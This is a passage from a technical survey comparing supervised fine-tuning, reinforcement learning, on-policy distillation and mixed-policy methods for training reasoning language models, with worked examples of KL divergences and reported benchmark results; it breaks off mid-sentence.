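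Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied forgetting, the loss of skills outside the training task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO under dozens of settings. They then compared how well the best runs of each method kept their scores on unrelated benchmarks at each level of skill on the new task. GRPO improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while models trained with SFT lost old skills as the new one improved, most sharply in the mathematics runs.

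The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification task, it explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the model, compared with 34 per cent for the total change in the weights. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL stays close to the original model because it learns from the model's own samples. They prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to that model in KL divergence. For example, if a student solves a problem by squaring in 20 per cent of its attempts, by substitution in 10 per cent, and fails in the rest, keeping only its successes gives two thirds squaring and one third substitution, the same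 ratio as before. This distribution is $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.2 nats, from the original student. A teacher that always substitutes is also always correct, but it is $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.3 nats, away. Real RL follows this result less closely, and long runs often concentrate on the most common solution.

One experiment compared four methods on the science questions to test whether the result came from training on the student's own text or from learning from failures. GRPO does both. A simplified version of GRPO trains only on the student's own correct answers. SFT trains on outside text without failures, and SimPO, which contrasts good and bad answers, trains on outside text with failures. The simplified version behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT, so the source of the text mattered and the failures did not.

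However, text from another source can also cause little forgetting if it resembles what the student would have written. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on answers from a model that RL had already trained, the trade-off between learning and forgetting matched RL's. In the image task, SFT caused less forgetting than RL when the labels were chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model. These experiments measured forgetting, not exploration, and a student that keeps all its general knowledge can still write nearly identical attempts at a problem.

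### Comparisons that stopped SFT too early

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some of SFT's reported failures come from too little training. They point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces, and that Huan and colleagues, in another well-known comparison, made only a few passes over their data.

They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass, the student was much better at mathematics, little better at code and science, and worse at following instructions, much as earlier studies had reported. Over eight passes, its scores outside mathematics typically fell at first, then recovered and overtook the original model's. By the end, its score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent on a coding benchmark and from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions.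 Responses became much longer during the dip and shorter again during the recovery, so unusually long responses may mean that SFT is unfinished.

Repetition was part of the reason. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes over 2,500 traces gave 61.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0 per cent for one pass over 20,000 traces. Clear, broad declines in performance appeared only after 16 passes at a doubled, constant learning rate. The recovery also depended on the student and the traces. InternLM2.5-20B ended up worse at following instructions than before training, and training on solutions from a public dataset lowered most of the Qwen models' scores. Training on long reasoning traces also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

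This weakens the claim that SFT can't generalise, but it doesn't settle how SFT affects exploration, because Ren and colleagues did not run RL afterwards. Eight passes may suit a model whose training ends with SFT but be too many for one that goes on to RL. Aphale and Liu's Qwen student, for example, was most accurate after 5.8 passes but then did worst in RL.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

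Distillation trains a student to match a teacher's probabilities, and it lets researchers change who writes the text while keeping everything else the same. On-policy distillation repeats these steps:

1. The current student writes a response to a problem.
2. The teacher processes that response without adding to it. At each position, it gives a probability to every token that could come next, based on the problem and the student's text so far.
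3. The student's own probabilities at the same positions provide the comparison, and a divergence measures the gap at each one.
4. The loss is the average gap over the response. An update changes the student's parameters to reduce it, treating the text as fixed.
5. The updated student writes a new response, to this problem or another.

In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the response in step 1 and the other steps stay the same. Both versions minimise

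$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n}),\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the response, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $D$ is the divergence. The symbol $\rho$ stands for the writer, which is $\pi_\theta$ in the on-policy version and $\pi_T$ in the off-policy one.

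A response of 100 tokens gives the student 100 sets of target probabilities, whereas RL would give it a single reward. The on-policy version also trains the student in states it reaches itself, which is the standard remedy for compounding errors. But the student has to generate new text throughout training, while developers can reuse a teacher's text. Both versions need a teacher whose probabilities are available and whose vocabulary matches the student's.

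### Forward and reverse KL

The divergence $D$ is usually one of two kinds. At one position, with $v$ running over the vocabulary, they are

$$D_{\text{forward}}=\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)},\qquad D_{\text{reverse}}=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher often produces. Reverse KL uses the student's probability instead, so it mainly penalises the student for producing tokens the teacher rarely does.

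Suppose the nested-root solution can start with only two tokens, "Let", which begins the substitution, and "Square", which begins the other method. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows both losses for three students and the upward push each loss gives to the student's logit for "Let". The push is $\pi_T-\pi_\theta$ for forward KL and $\pi_\theta\,(D_{\text{reverse}}-\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_T))$ for reverse KL.

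| Student's probability of "Let" | Forward KL | Push towards "Let" | Reverse KL | Push towards "Let" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 2.09 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.050 |
| 0.0001 | 4.85 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.001 |

Forward and reverse KL behave alike while the student still uses the substitution fairly often. Once the student has almost stopped using it, forward KL pushes hard to bring it back and reverse KL hardly pushes at all. The penalty for leaving the method out is small under reverse KL, which is only 0.92 for a student that never substitutes. Reverse KL can also push too hard. If the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the teacher gives one of them a probability of one in a million, the push against that token is 3.5 under reverse KL and 0.5 under forward KL, where it can never exceed 1.

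Researchers usually pair forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's, partly because each loss is easy to estimate from tokens sampled by the matching model. But either loss can be used with either model's text if it is computed over the whole vocabulary.

### Changing the writer, the divergence and the learning rate separately

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested all eight combinations of two writers of the training text, two divergences and two learning rates. The students were copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the teachers were 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained separately for each task. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown puzzles with three numbers. The team trained each student for 150 updates, with 32 responses per update, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

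Averaged over the three tasks, the best on-policy student scored 72 per cent and the best off-policy student scored 73. Students trained with forward KL scored 71 to 73 per cent regardless of who wrote the text or which of the two learning rates was used, while those trained with reverse KL scored anywhere from 35 to 72.

| Divergence | Learning rate | Student wrote the text (%) | Teacher wrote the text (%) |
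|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Forward KL | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| Reverse KL | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 69.3 | 5.7 |
| Reverse KL | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 59.3 | 46.0 |

At the lower learning rate, who wrote the training text made a difference of about one point under forward KL and 64 under reverse KL. The 5.7 per cent result varied a lot between seeds. Forward KL was also less stable on this task than on average across the three tasks, losing up to 11 points at the higher learning rate.

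The learning rate largely determined how much the students forgot. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, and at the higher rate they fell by 11.2 to 14.0, regardless of who wrote the training text. Piskorz and colleagues tried six learning rates on the Countdown task, and the off-policy students forgot slightly less than the on-policy ones in nearly every matched pair. With forward KL, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy on the new task.

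The learning rate may also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues earlier found that RL changes far fewer weights than SFT. Among the published models they compared, the median learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$ for SFT and $5\times10^{-7}$ for RL and related methods. In Piskorz and colleagues' own runs, 85 to 90 per cent of the weights barely moved at the lower rate and 52 to 60 per cent at the higher one, and who wrote the training text again made little difference.

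These results seem to conflict with *RL's Razor*, where on-policy methods forgot less. Different learning rates don't fully explain the conflict, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best of many settings for each method. Another possible explanation is that the text from Piskorz and colleagues' teachers was already close to what the students would write, since the teachers and students come from the same model family. That would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that SFT on text from an RL-trained model did no extra harm.

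### Text between the student's and the teacher's

Piskorz and colleagues also blended the two writers. For each token, the blended writer's probability is proportional to

$$\pi_\theta(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\;\pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}.$$

Setting $\lambda=-1$ gives the teacher, $\lambda=1$ gives the student and $\lambda=0$ gives an even blend. If the student assigns "Let" a probability of 0.01 and the teacher assigns it 0.6, the even blend assigns it 0.11. Values below −1 or above 1 exaggerate the differences between the two models.

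On Countdown, students trained with forward KL scored above 80 per cent across the whole range of mixes of student and teacher text. Students trained with reverse KL at the lower learning rate did well when the text was closer to the student's and poorly when it was closer to the teacher's. The mathematics predicts this difference. A small change in the mix changes the forward-KL update by at most a proportionally small amount, provided the model's scores aren't too sensitive to its parameters. Reverse KL has no such limit, because a single token that is likely under the student and nearly impossible under the teacher can dominate the update.

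On-policy forward KL eventually produced good results, but early in training the students' text became largely incoherent. The teacher's predictions on this text were almost as uncertain as the students', and the loss was small only because both models were close to guessing. Coherence then returned from the start of the response onwards, as better early tokens gave the teacher a sensible context for predicting later ones. At step 50, the science student scored well at sampling temperatures up to 0.7 but much worse at 1.0, the temperature that many RL runs use. High entropy in a checkpoint can therefore reflect noise rather than a range of useful methods.

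### Coverage, harder problems and later RL

Forward KL gave better coverage. Among students with similar pass@1 on Countdown, those trained with forward KL had clearly higher pass@10, and the choice of divergence affected coverage more than the choice of writer did. The two-token example would suggest better coverage from forward KL, since it pushes the student to keep methods it has almost stopped using.

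On-policy text did help on harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues tested the same students, without further training, on Countdown puzzles with four numbers instead of three. At the lower learning rate, under both divergences, students that had learned from their own text had pass@k scores 10 to 15 per cent higher than those that had learned from the teacher's.

The team then trained the students on four-number puzzles with 300 steps of RL, using groups of eight. This is the most direct evidence on whether off-policy text harms later RL, and the advantage of on-policy text did not reliably last. Students that had learned with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed. The students with the highest final rewards had learned from the teacher's text, with forward KL at the lower rate or reverse KL at the higher one, and had started RL with almost no correct answers.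 Because some of these students also used reverse KL, it doesn't explain the collapses by itself.

The curves show rewards on the training puzzles, not accuracy on new ones. Each setting had three students with different seeds, but every RL run used the same seed. The ranking could change with different RL settings, though the result is evidence against the view that teacher-written text necessarily leaves a student unable to explore.

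Who writes the text can also affect how much of the teacher's style the student picks up. In one experiment, Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and trained students on science questions without giving them that instruction. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish, but the one trained on-policy with reverse KL still reasoned mostly in English. This is probably because the teacher, given English text to continue, still predicted English, so the student could stay close to its predictions without changing language. The experiment had one run per condition. If the result holds for other habits, on-policy training with reverse KL could limit how much a student copies a teacher's unhelpful style, with some loss of coverage.

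Responses in the main experiments were short; those from the Llama teachers averaged 94 to 135 tokens. In a test on mathematics problems where the teacher's responses averaged 622 tokens, on-policy text with reverse KL did best, raising the MATH-500 score from 53.1 to 59.0 per cent. This is what one would expect if errors accumulate over longer text, but each condition had one run, and the team chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on MATH-500 itself.

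### Matching SFT's data to RL's

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether SFT would generalise as well as RL if it had comparable data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics. They then trained fresh copies of the pretrained model by SFT on the same problems, using traces from a stronger teacher (Qwen3-14B), from the RL-trained model, or from a mix of the two.

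In one comparison, SFT used one correct trace per problem, about 15,000 in total. In another, it used about 138,000 traces, the same as the number of RL rollouts, and 98,641 of them ended in wrong answers. The model's average score on the 12 benchmarks was 33.8 before training and 43.8 after RL.

| Source of the SFT traces | One trace per problem | As many traces as RL's rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger teacher | 34.9 | 36.7 |
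| RL-trained copy of the student | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mix | 40.1 (30% from the teacher) | 44.4 (10% from the teacher) |

With enough traces from a model close to the student, SFT matched RL. The best mix scored 0.6 higher than RL, but that difference is no larger than its standard error, which leaves out variation between training runs. The amount of distinct text mattered as well as its source, since general reasoning scores fell when Hou and colleagues used fewer distinct traces and repeated them to keep the compute about the same.

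Much of the gap between sources may reflect answer format. In the one-trace comparison, two related benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for about 70 per cent of the teacher-trained student's shortfall against RL. The student scored about 1 per cent on each. Guessing would score about 10 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. The lower score suggests that the student often failed to give an answer the grader could read.

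More data may also help because it exposes the student to more rare solution methods. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in the traces, which gave 138 categories, most of them rare. Larger sets covered more of the rare ones. A student trained only on traces that used common methods solved 40 MMLU-Pro questions with rare methods, compared with 108 for a student trained on the unrestricted set.

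The best SFT data in this study came from a model already trained with RL, so the approach still relied on RL. But a student trained on this fixed text, which it had not written, generalised as well as one that had practised on its own attempts. Hou and colleagues did not test how their students would respond to further RL.

### On-policy distillation between SFT and RL

*Beyond SFT-to-RL* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a method that adds a stage of on-policy distillation between a cold start and RL. The students, Qwen3-VL vision-language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first imitated about 1.37 million traces from Google's Gemini models.

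Outsiders can't see Gemini's token probabilities, so the team could not compute a KL divergence. Instead, they trained a separate model, called a discriminator, to distinguish Gemini's responses from the student's. It gives each response a score $D$, and training minimises $-\log\sigma(D(y^+)-D(y^-))$, where $y^+$ is Gemini's response, $y^-$ is the student's and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.20 if Gemini's response scores 2.0 and the student's scores 0.5, and 0.69 if both score 2.0.

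The student's reward is the discriminator's score for its response, and GRPO compares 16 responses to each problem. This trains the student to write responses that the discriminator classifies as Gemini's, while the discriminator continues training to tell the two apart. Researchers call this black-box distillation because it needs only the teacher's text. Two wrong answers can get different scores, so this stage doesn't need groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

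The discriminator judges the student's description of the image separately from its reasoning. After RL, the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 66.2 with both judgements, 64.8 with only the reasoning judgement and 63.8 with only the description judgement.

Wang and colleagues also sampled 16 rollouts per problem from the smaller student at each stage and counted the groups of rollouts that included both right and wrong answers. The last two columns are averages over seven benchmarks of questions about images.

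| Student before RL | Mixed groups (%) | Rollouts correct (%) | Benchmark average before RL | Benchmark average after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 70.8 | 44.3 | 59.7 | 63.8 |
| After SFT | 64.1 | 39.7 | 56.8 | 61.8 |
| After SFT and distillation | 75.4 | 40.6 | 57.2 | 66.2 |

SFT reduced the share of mixed groups, and the extra stage raised it above the original level. Accuracy hardly changed during that stage, but RL then added nine points, compared with five after SFT alone. The three students ranked in the same order after RL as they had by share of mixed groups. Three students with single runs can't establish a general relationship, but the result matches what the calculation for mixed groups would predict. The larger student finished at 69.3 with the extra stage and 63.3 without it.

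The student that skipped the extra stage got 500 more RL updates to make up for the 500 that stage took. Extending its RL from 2,000 to 5,000 updates didn't help either, and its average fell from 61.8 to 61.3. However, the team chose the RL problems so that the distilled student would solve them in 20 to 80 per cent of its attempts. At those rates, at least 97 per cent of its groups of 16 attempts would include both correct and incorrect ones. The other students trained on the same problems, which may have suited them less well.

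The SFT cold start was necessary despite the harm it did. When Wang and colleagues skipped it and began with distillation, the final average was 49.4, worse than the untrained model. They think the original model's responses were so unlike Gemini's that the discriminator could always tell them apart, which left the student nothing useful to learn from.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text, because the extra stage also changed the loss and the reward. It shows that a student can become more like its teacher without losing variety. By a text-similarity measure, the student's responses were closer to Gemini's after distillation than after SFT alone, and its groups of responses were more often mixed.

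### How much of the problem comes from off-policy text

Training on off-policy text probably causes only a small part of the exploration problem by itself, at least for short responses. Piskorz and colleagues' student models learned from teacher-written text without losing accuracy or general skills when the divergence and learning rate were suitable, and some were the best starting points for RL. The choice of divergence affected coverage more than who wrote the text. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the text's distance from what the student would write and the number of distinct solutions it contains also matter.

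Part of the harm from ordinary SFT may come from how little a fixed trace shows of the teacher's behaviour. SFT is a form of off-policy forward KL in which one sampled token replaces the teacher's full set of probabilities. If the trace uses the substitution, SFT's target for "Let" at that point is 1, although the teacher would choose it only 60 per cent of the time. Repeated passes therefore push the student's probability of squaring towards zero. With the full probabilities, the target stays at 0.6 however often the student sees the problem.

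Piskorz and colleagues trained each student on about 4,800 responses, or between one and two passes over the problems. Their results show that off-policy text can be harmless in a short cold start, but not that it would remain harmless over many passes through the same text.

It also covers only small students, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and responses of at most 2,000 tokens. Off-policy text should do the most harm on long responses, where errors can compound over more tokens. If a student departs from the teacher once per 10,000 tokens on average, a 100-token response has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing a departure. Corrections for the source of the text, such as Zhang, Xu and colleagues' PEAR, are therefore likely to matter more for long reasoning traces than these experiments suggest.

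## Mixing teacher traces into RL

Some researchers skip the separate cold start and add teacher traces to RL instead, hoping to teach the student new ways of solving problems without an SFT stage that narrows what it tries. This approach is sometimes called mixed-policy training because it uses text from the teacher and the student at the same time. Three examples from 2025, LUFFY, SRFT and HPT, all train on the same set of about 46,000 mathematics problems, each with a correct trace from DeepSeek-R1.

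### LUFFY: a teacher trace in every group

Ordinary GRPO compares eight of the student's own rollouts. LUFFY, introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaces one of the eight with the teacher's trace. The trace ends in the right answer, so its reward is always 1.

This version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the student's seven rollouts all fail, the average is 0.125, so the teacher's trace scores +0.875 and each rollout scores −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the trace scores +0.125 and the failed rollout scores −0.875. If all seven succeed, every score is zero. The student therefore imitates the teacher most on problems where all its rollouts fail, and less as it improves.

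The trace also gives GRPO something to learn from when every student rollout fails. On a problem that the student solves 2 per cent of the time, adding the trace raises the share of groups with both correct and incorrect answers from 15 per cent to nearly all.

Teacher traces are difficult to use in GRPO because its objective divides the student's current probability for a token by the probability given by the model that wrote it. This ratio stays close to 1 for rollouts, which a slightly older copy of the student wrote. For traces, the ratio needs the teacher's probabilities, which public datasets usually leave out, and the two models may split text into different tokens. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, so the ratio $r$ equals the student's own probability.

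A teacher token that the student finds unlikely then gets almost no update. In their tests, the student mostly reinforced teacher tokens it already favoured, and its entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary RL. They therefore replaced $r$ with

$$f(r)=\frac{r}{r+0.1}.$$

Before multiplying by the trace's score, the upward push on the student's logit for the teacher's token is $r(1-r)$ with the plain ratio and $0.1\,r(1-r)/(r+0.1)^2$ with the reshaped one. Under SFT it is $1-r$.

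| Student's probability of the teacher's token | SFT | Plain ratio | Reshaped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Reshaping the ratio shifts the strongest push to tokens that the student gives a probability of about 0.08, which is low but not extremely low. A token at 0.001 gets ten times the push it would get from the plain ratio, but only a hundredth of the push it would get from SFT. Accuracy rose quickly with the plain ratio and then settled at the level of ordinary RL, whereas it kept improving with the reshaped ratio.

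With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1 over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for SFT followed by RL, 45.5 for Yan and colleagues' own run of ordinary RL, and 43.7 for the best earlier RL model. On three tests of science and general knowledge, LUFFY averaged 57.8, which was 6.2 points above the best earlier RL model but only 0.5 above their run of ordinary RL. SFT followed by RL averaged 44.8 on those tests, which Yan and colleagues attributed to rigid copying. LUFFY also used 59 per cent as much GPU time as SFT followed by RL.

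### SRFT and HPT: an SFT loss inside RL

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, also put a teacher trace in the group, but add an ordinary imitation loss on the same trace. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}=0.5\,e^{-H}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}}+0.1\,e^{H}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the imitation loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}}$ is the RL loss for the trace, with the teacher's probability again set to 1. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}$ makes the student's correct rollouts more likely, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}$ makes its incorrect ones less likely. $H$ is the student's current entropy, held constant when computing the gradient.

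Fu and colleagues lower the weight on imitation when the student is uncertain, because they expect text from another model to disrupt it more than it would a confident student. They also lower the weight on the student's own successes when it becomes overconfident, to keep it from repeating them.

These weights vary little at the entropies most students in this report have had before RL. Between 0.1 and 0.4 nats, the weight on imitation falls from 0.45 to 0.34 and the weight on successes rises from 0.11 to 0.15. Fu and colleagues tested each weight by fixing it at 1.0, which lowered average accuracy by 4.0 points for imitation and 2.9 for successes. But 1.0 is twice the largest value the imitation weight can take, and several times the usual weight on successes. The test therefore shows that smaller weights help, but not that they need to depend on entropy.

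SRFT averaged 59.1 over five mathematics benchmarks, 9.0 points above the best model trained by RL alone. Fu and colleagues' SFT baseline scored 54.3, and adding RL raised it only to 54.5, so RL seemed to help very little after an SFT cold start. SRFT also averaged 62.5 on the three tests outside mathematics, versus 57.8 for LUFFY.

HPT, which Lv and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a simpler rule. Limozin and colleagues describe it in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*:

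$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if every rollout in the group fails,}\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

HPT thus uses imitation when every attempt in a group fails, because such groups give GRPO no learning signal. It therefore imitates often on problems the student rarely solves and almost never on problems the student solves half the time. Lv and colleagues reported that HPT averaged 52.7 on LUFFY's six mathematics benchmarks and 59.0 on the three other tests.

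### Two bugs that weakened the SFT baselines

All these gains are measured against SFT, but in April 2026 Limozin and colleagues showed that the SFT runs in several of the papers were faulty because of two bugs in widely used training software.

The more serious fault is in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A full batch of traces often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the student. To save more GPU memory, some teams keep the optimiser in the computer's main memory, so the software has to copy the gradients there. After a change in September 2024, DeepSpeed copied them only after the first micro-batch. If a batch of 64 traces were split into eight micro-batches, the student would learn from only eight traces. The fault is easy to miss because it doesn't crash the training run.

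The other bug is that some programs average the loss within each micro-batch and then average the results, instead of averaging over all the tokens in the batch. Suppose one micro-batch has 1,000 response tokens with an average loss of 0.2, and another has 9,000 with an average of 0.4. The correct average is 0.38, but these programs compute 0.30, because each token in the smaller micro-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the larger one. Pretraining doesn't have this problem, because developers pack its text into pieces of equal length.

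Limozin and colleagues repeated the SFT stage with the bugs fixed separately and together, and averaged the scores over six benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. The average was 48.3 with neither bug fixed, 49.1 with only the loss fixed, 53.4 with only the optimiser fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. Training with a separate program that had neither bug gave 53.8.

The optimiser bug affected only the SFT side of the comparison. Yan and colleagues ran SFT with OpenRLHF, which can use DeepSpeed, but wrote LUFFY in a framework that doesn't use it. Ma, Liang and colleagues probably had the same problem in their comparison with ReLIFT, a method that alternates RL with SFT on the problems the student fails. They haven't released the settings for their SFT baseline, so Limozin and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

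The SRFT comparison had a different weakness, the low learning rate of its SFT baseline. Fu and colleagues wrote that they had tuned every baseline, but they trained the SFT student at a tenth of the rate used for LUFFY's SFT student. When Limozin and colleagues reran SFT, it scored 48.3 with Fu and colleagues' settings and 53.8 with the higher rate, which cut SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

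### The corrected comparison

The table shows the corrected results beside those of the mixed-policy methods. The first two score columns are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the last is for Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with less mathematical knowledge. Prefix-RFT is another mixed-policy method, in which the student continues part of a teacher's trace and trains on the combined text.

| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen | Three other tests, Qwen | Five mathematics benchmarks, Llama |
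|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT, as first reported | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT, as first reported | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT, as first reported | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

On mathematics, a sound cold start followed by RL beat every mixed-policy method on both models. SRFT scores lower here than its original 59.1 because the average now includes AIME 2025, on which it did badly. The corrected pipeline averages 62.5 on Fu and colleagues' five benchmarks, compared with 54.5 for the version they used as a baseline.

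The 3.8-point lead over SRFT could come from differences between research groups' set-ups. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below Yan and colleagues' figure, a gap as large as the lead over SRFT. The 22-point lead on Llama is much too large to explain this way, although the scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT came from runs with a simpler prompt. That prompt was used because Llama was thought unable to follow the full one, but it could after a correct SFT stage.

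The Llama result matches the prediction from the calculation for mixed groups. After SFT, the student earned about 60 per cent of the possible reward from the first step of RL, while LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30 per cent in 500 steps. Weak imitation may partly explain LUFFY's result. A model that knows little mathematics gives many of the teacher's tokens a very low probability, and the reshaped ratio hardly raises their probability.

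SRFT kept its lead over the corrected pipeline outside mathematics, with 62.5 against 59.9. Most of that gap comes from GPQA Diamond, where the scores were 46.4 and 40.6. That test has 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the lead could be partly due to chance. The corrected pipeline did fix the much larger failure reported by Yan and colleagues, whose SFT-then-RL student scored only 24.2 on the same test. SFT alone still scored 24.6, about what guessing would give on four options, so most of the recovery came from RL.

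Limozin and colleagues also found that, with a learning rate five times higher, 50 steps of RL gave almost all the benefit of 500. The whole two-stage pipeline then used about 55 per cent of LUFFY's compute. Ding and colleagues, who had found mixed-policy methods unstable, reached the same ranking with a different student and different data.

The study doesn't rule out every use of teacher traces in RL. It covers only mathematics training on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and all the mixed-policy methods started from models without a cold start. Limozin and colleagues point out that a mixed-policy stage might still help after a sound cold start.

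### Teacher text as a hint

LUFFY, SRFT and HPT train the student to produce the teacher's text. Other methods give the student part of a solution, let it write the rest, and train it only on what it wrote. The student therefore learns from its own text, as it does in on-policy distillation.

The nested-root problem shows why mixing in teacher traces is attractive. Suppose the student almost never finds the substitution alone, but finishes correctly one time in four when it starts from the line "set $y=\sqrt{a+x}$". If it makes eight attempts per group from that line, about nine in ten groups will contain both successes and failures.

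*POPE*, by Qu, Setlur and colleagues, applied this idea to hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. The problems came with written solutions, mostly by humans. The researchers cut each solution at several evenly spaced points and kept the shortest opening from which the student succeeded at least once. If no opening worked, they chose a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the RL prompts included the opening and an instruction to build on it, and the other half gave the same problems without it.

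The student eventually has to solve problems without hints, so the method works only if the skill transfers. Qu and colleagues think it does because a reasoning model often goes back over the hint, checks it or restarts, and so practises in situations it could have reached alone. To test this, they told the student to continue without repeating or rephrasing the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them, as their explanation predicts.

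One experiment compared hints with imitation on the same problems. In one version, the student imitated the full written solutions. In another, it imitated the opening plus a correct continuation it had written itself. The hard problems in the table are the training problems, while AIME 2025 is a separate test.

| Training on hard problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
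|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 77.3 |
| RL | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 81.4 |
| RL with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 82.6 |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 64.1 |
| SFT on openings and own continuations | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 77.6 |

Hints raised pass@16 on the hard problems more than any other method, and both kinds of SFT did worse than RL alone. The two SFT rows are hard to interpret because Qu and colleagues describe these baselines as SFT followed by RL, but then present RL after SFT as a further test in an appendix, so the scores may be for SFT alone. In that appendix, which also shows the entropy collapse mentioned earlier, RL after SFT solved practically no more problems than plain RL. Training on human solutions is also a harsher test of SFT than training on a reasoning model's traces, because human solutions are terse and leave out the checking that a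 reasoning model relies on.

Hints mattered most when the training set also contained easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems added, plain RL reached a pass@1 of 2.2 per cent on the hard problems, because training concentrated on problems that already earned rewards. RL with hints reached 14.0 per cent. Qu and colleagues couldn't get LUFFY to train stably on their hard problems with the human solutions.

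### Hints from the student's own rare successes

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took traces from the student itself instead of a teacher. (Amrith Setlur worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.) The team chose 1,000 problems that their Llama student had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until it solved each one once. They cut each successful trace at three random points, 40 to 80 per cent of the way through, and kept the part before each cut as an opening. They then trained on the 1,000 original problems and the 3,000 problems with openings, with no gradient on the openings.

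Setlur and colleagues prove that adding easier versions of a problem, which start the student from the opening of a successful trace, doesn't change the best solution, provided some student of the kind being trained could reproduce all the successful traces. No student can do better from an opening than the best possible student does from scratch, because the best student could write that opening itself. A student that always solves the original problems by reproducing the traces also solves every version with an opening, so it is optimal with or without the easier versions.

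They also bound how far the trained student falls short of the best reward:

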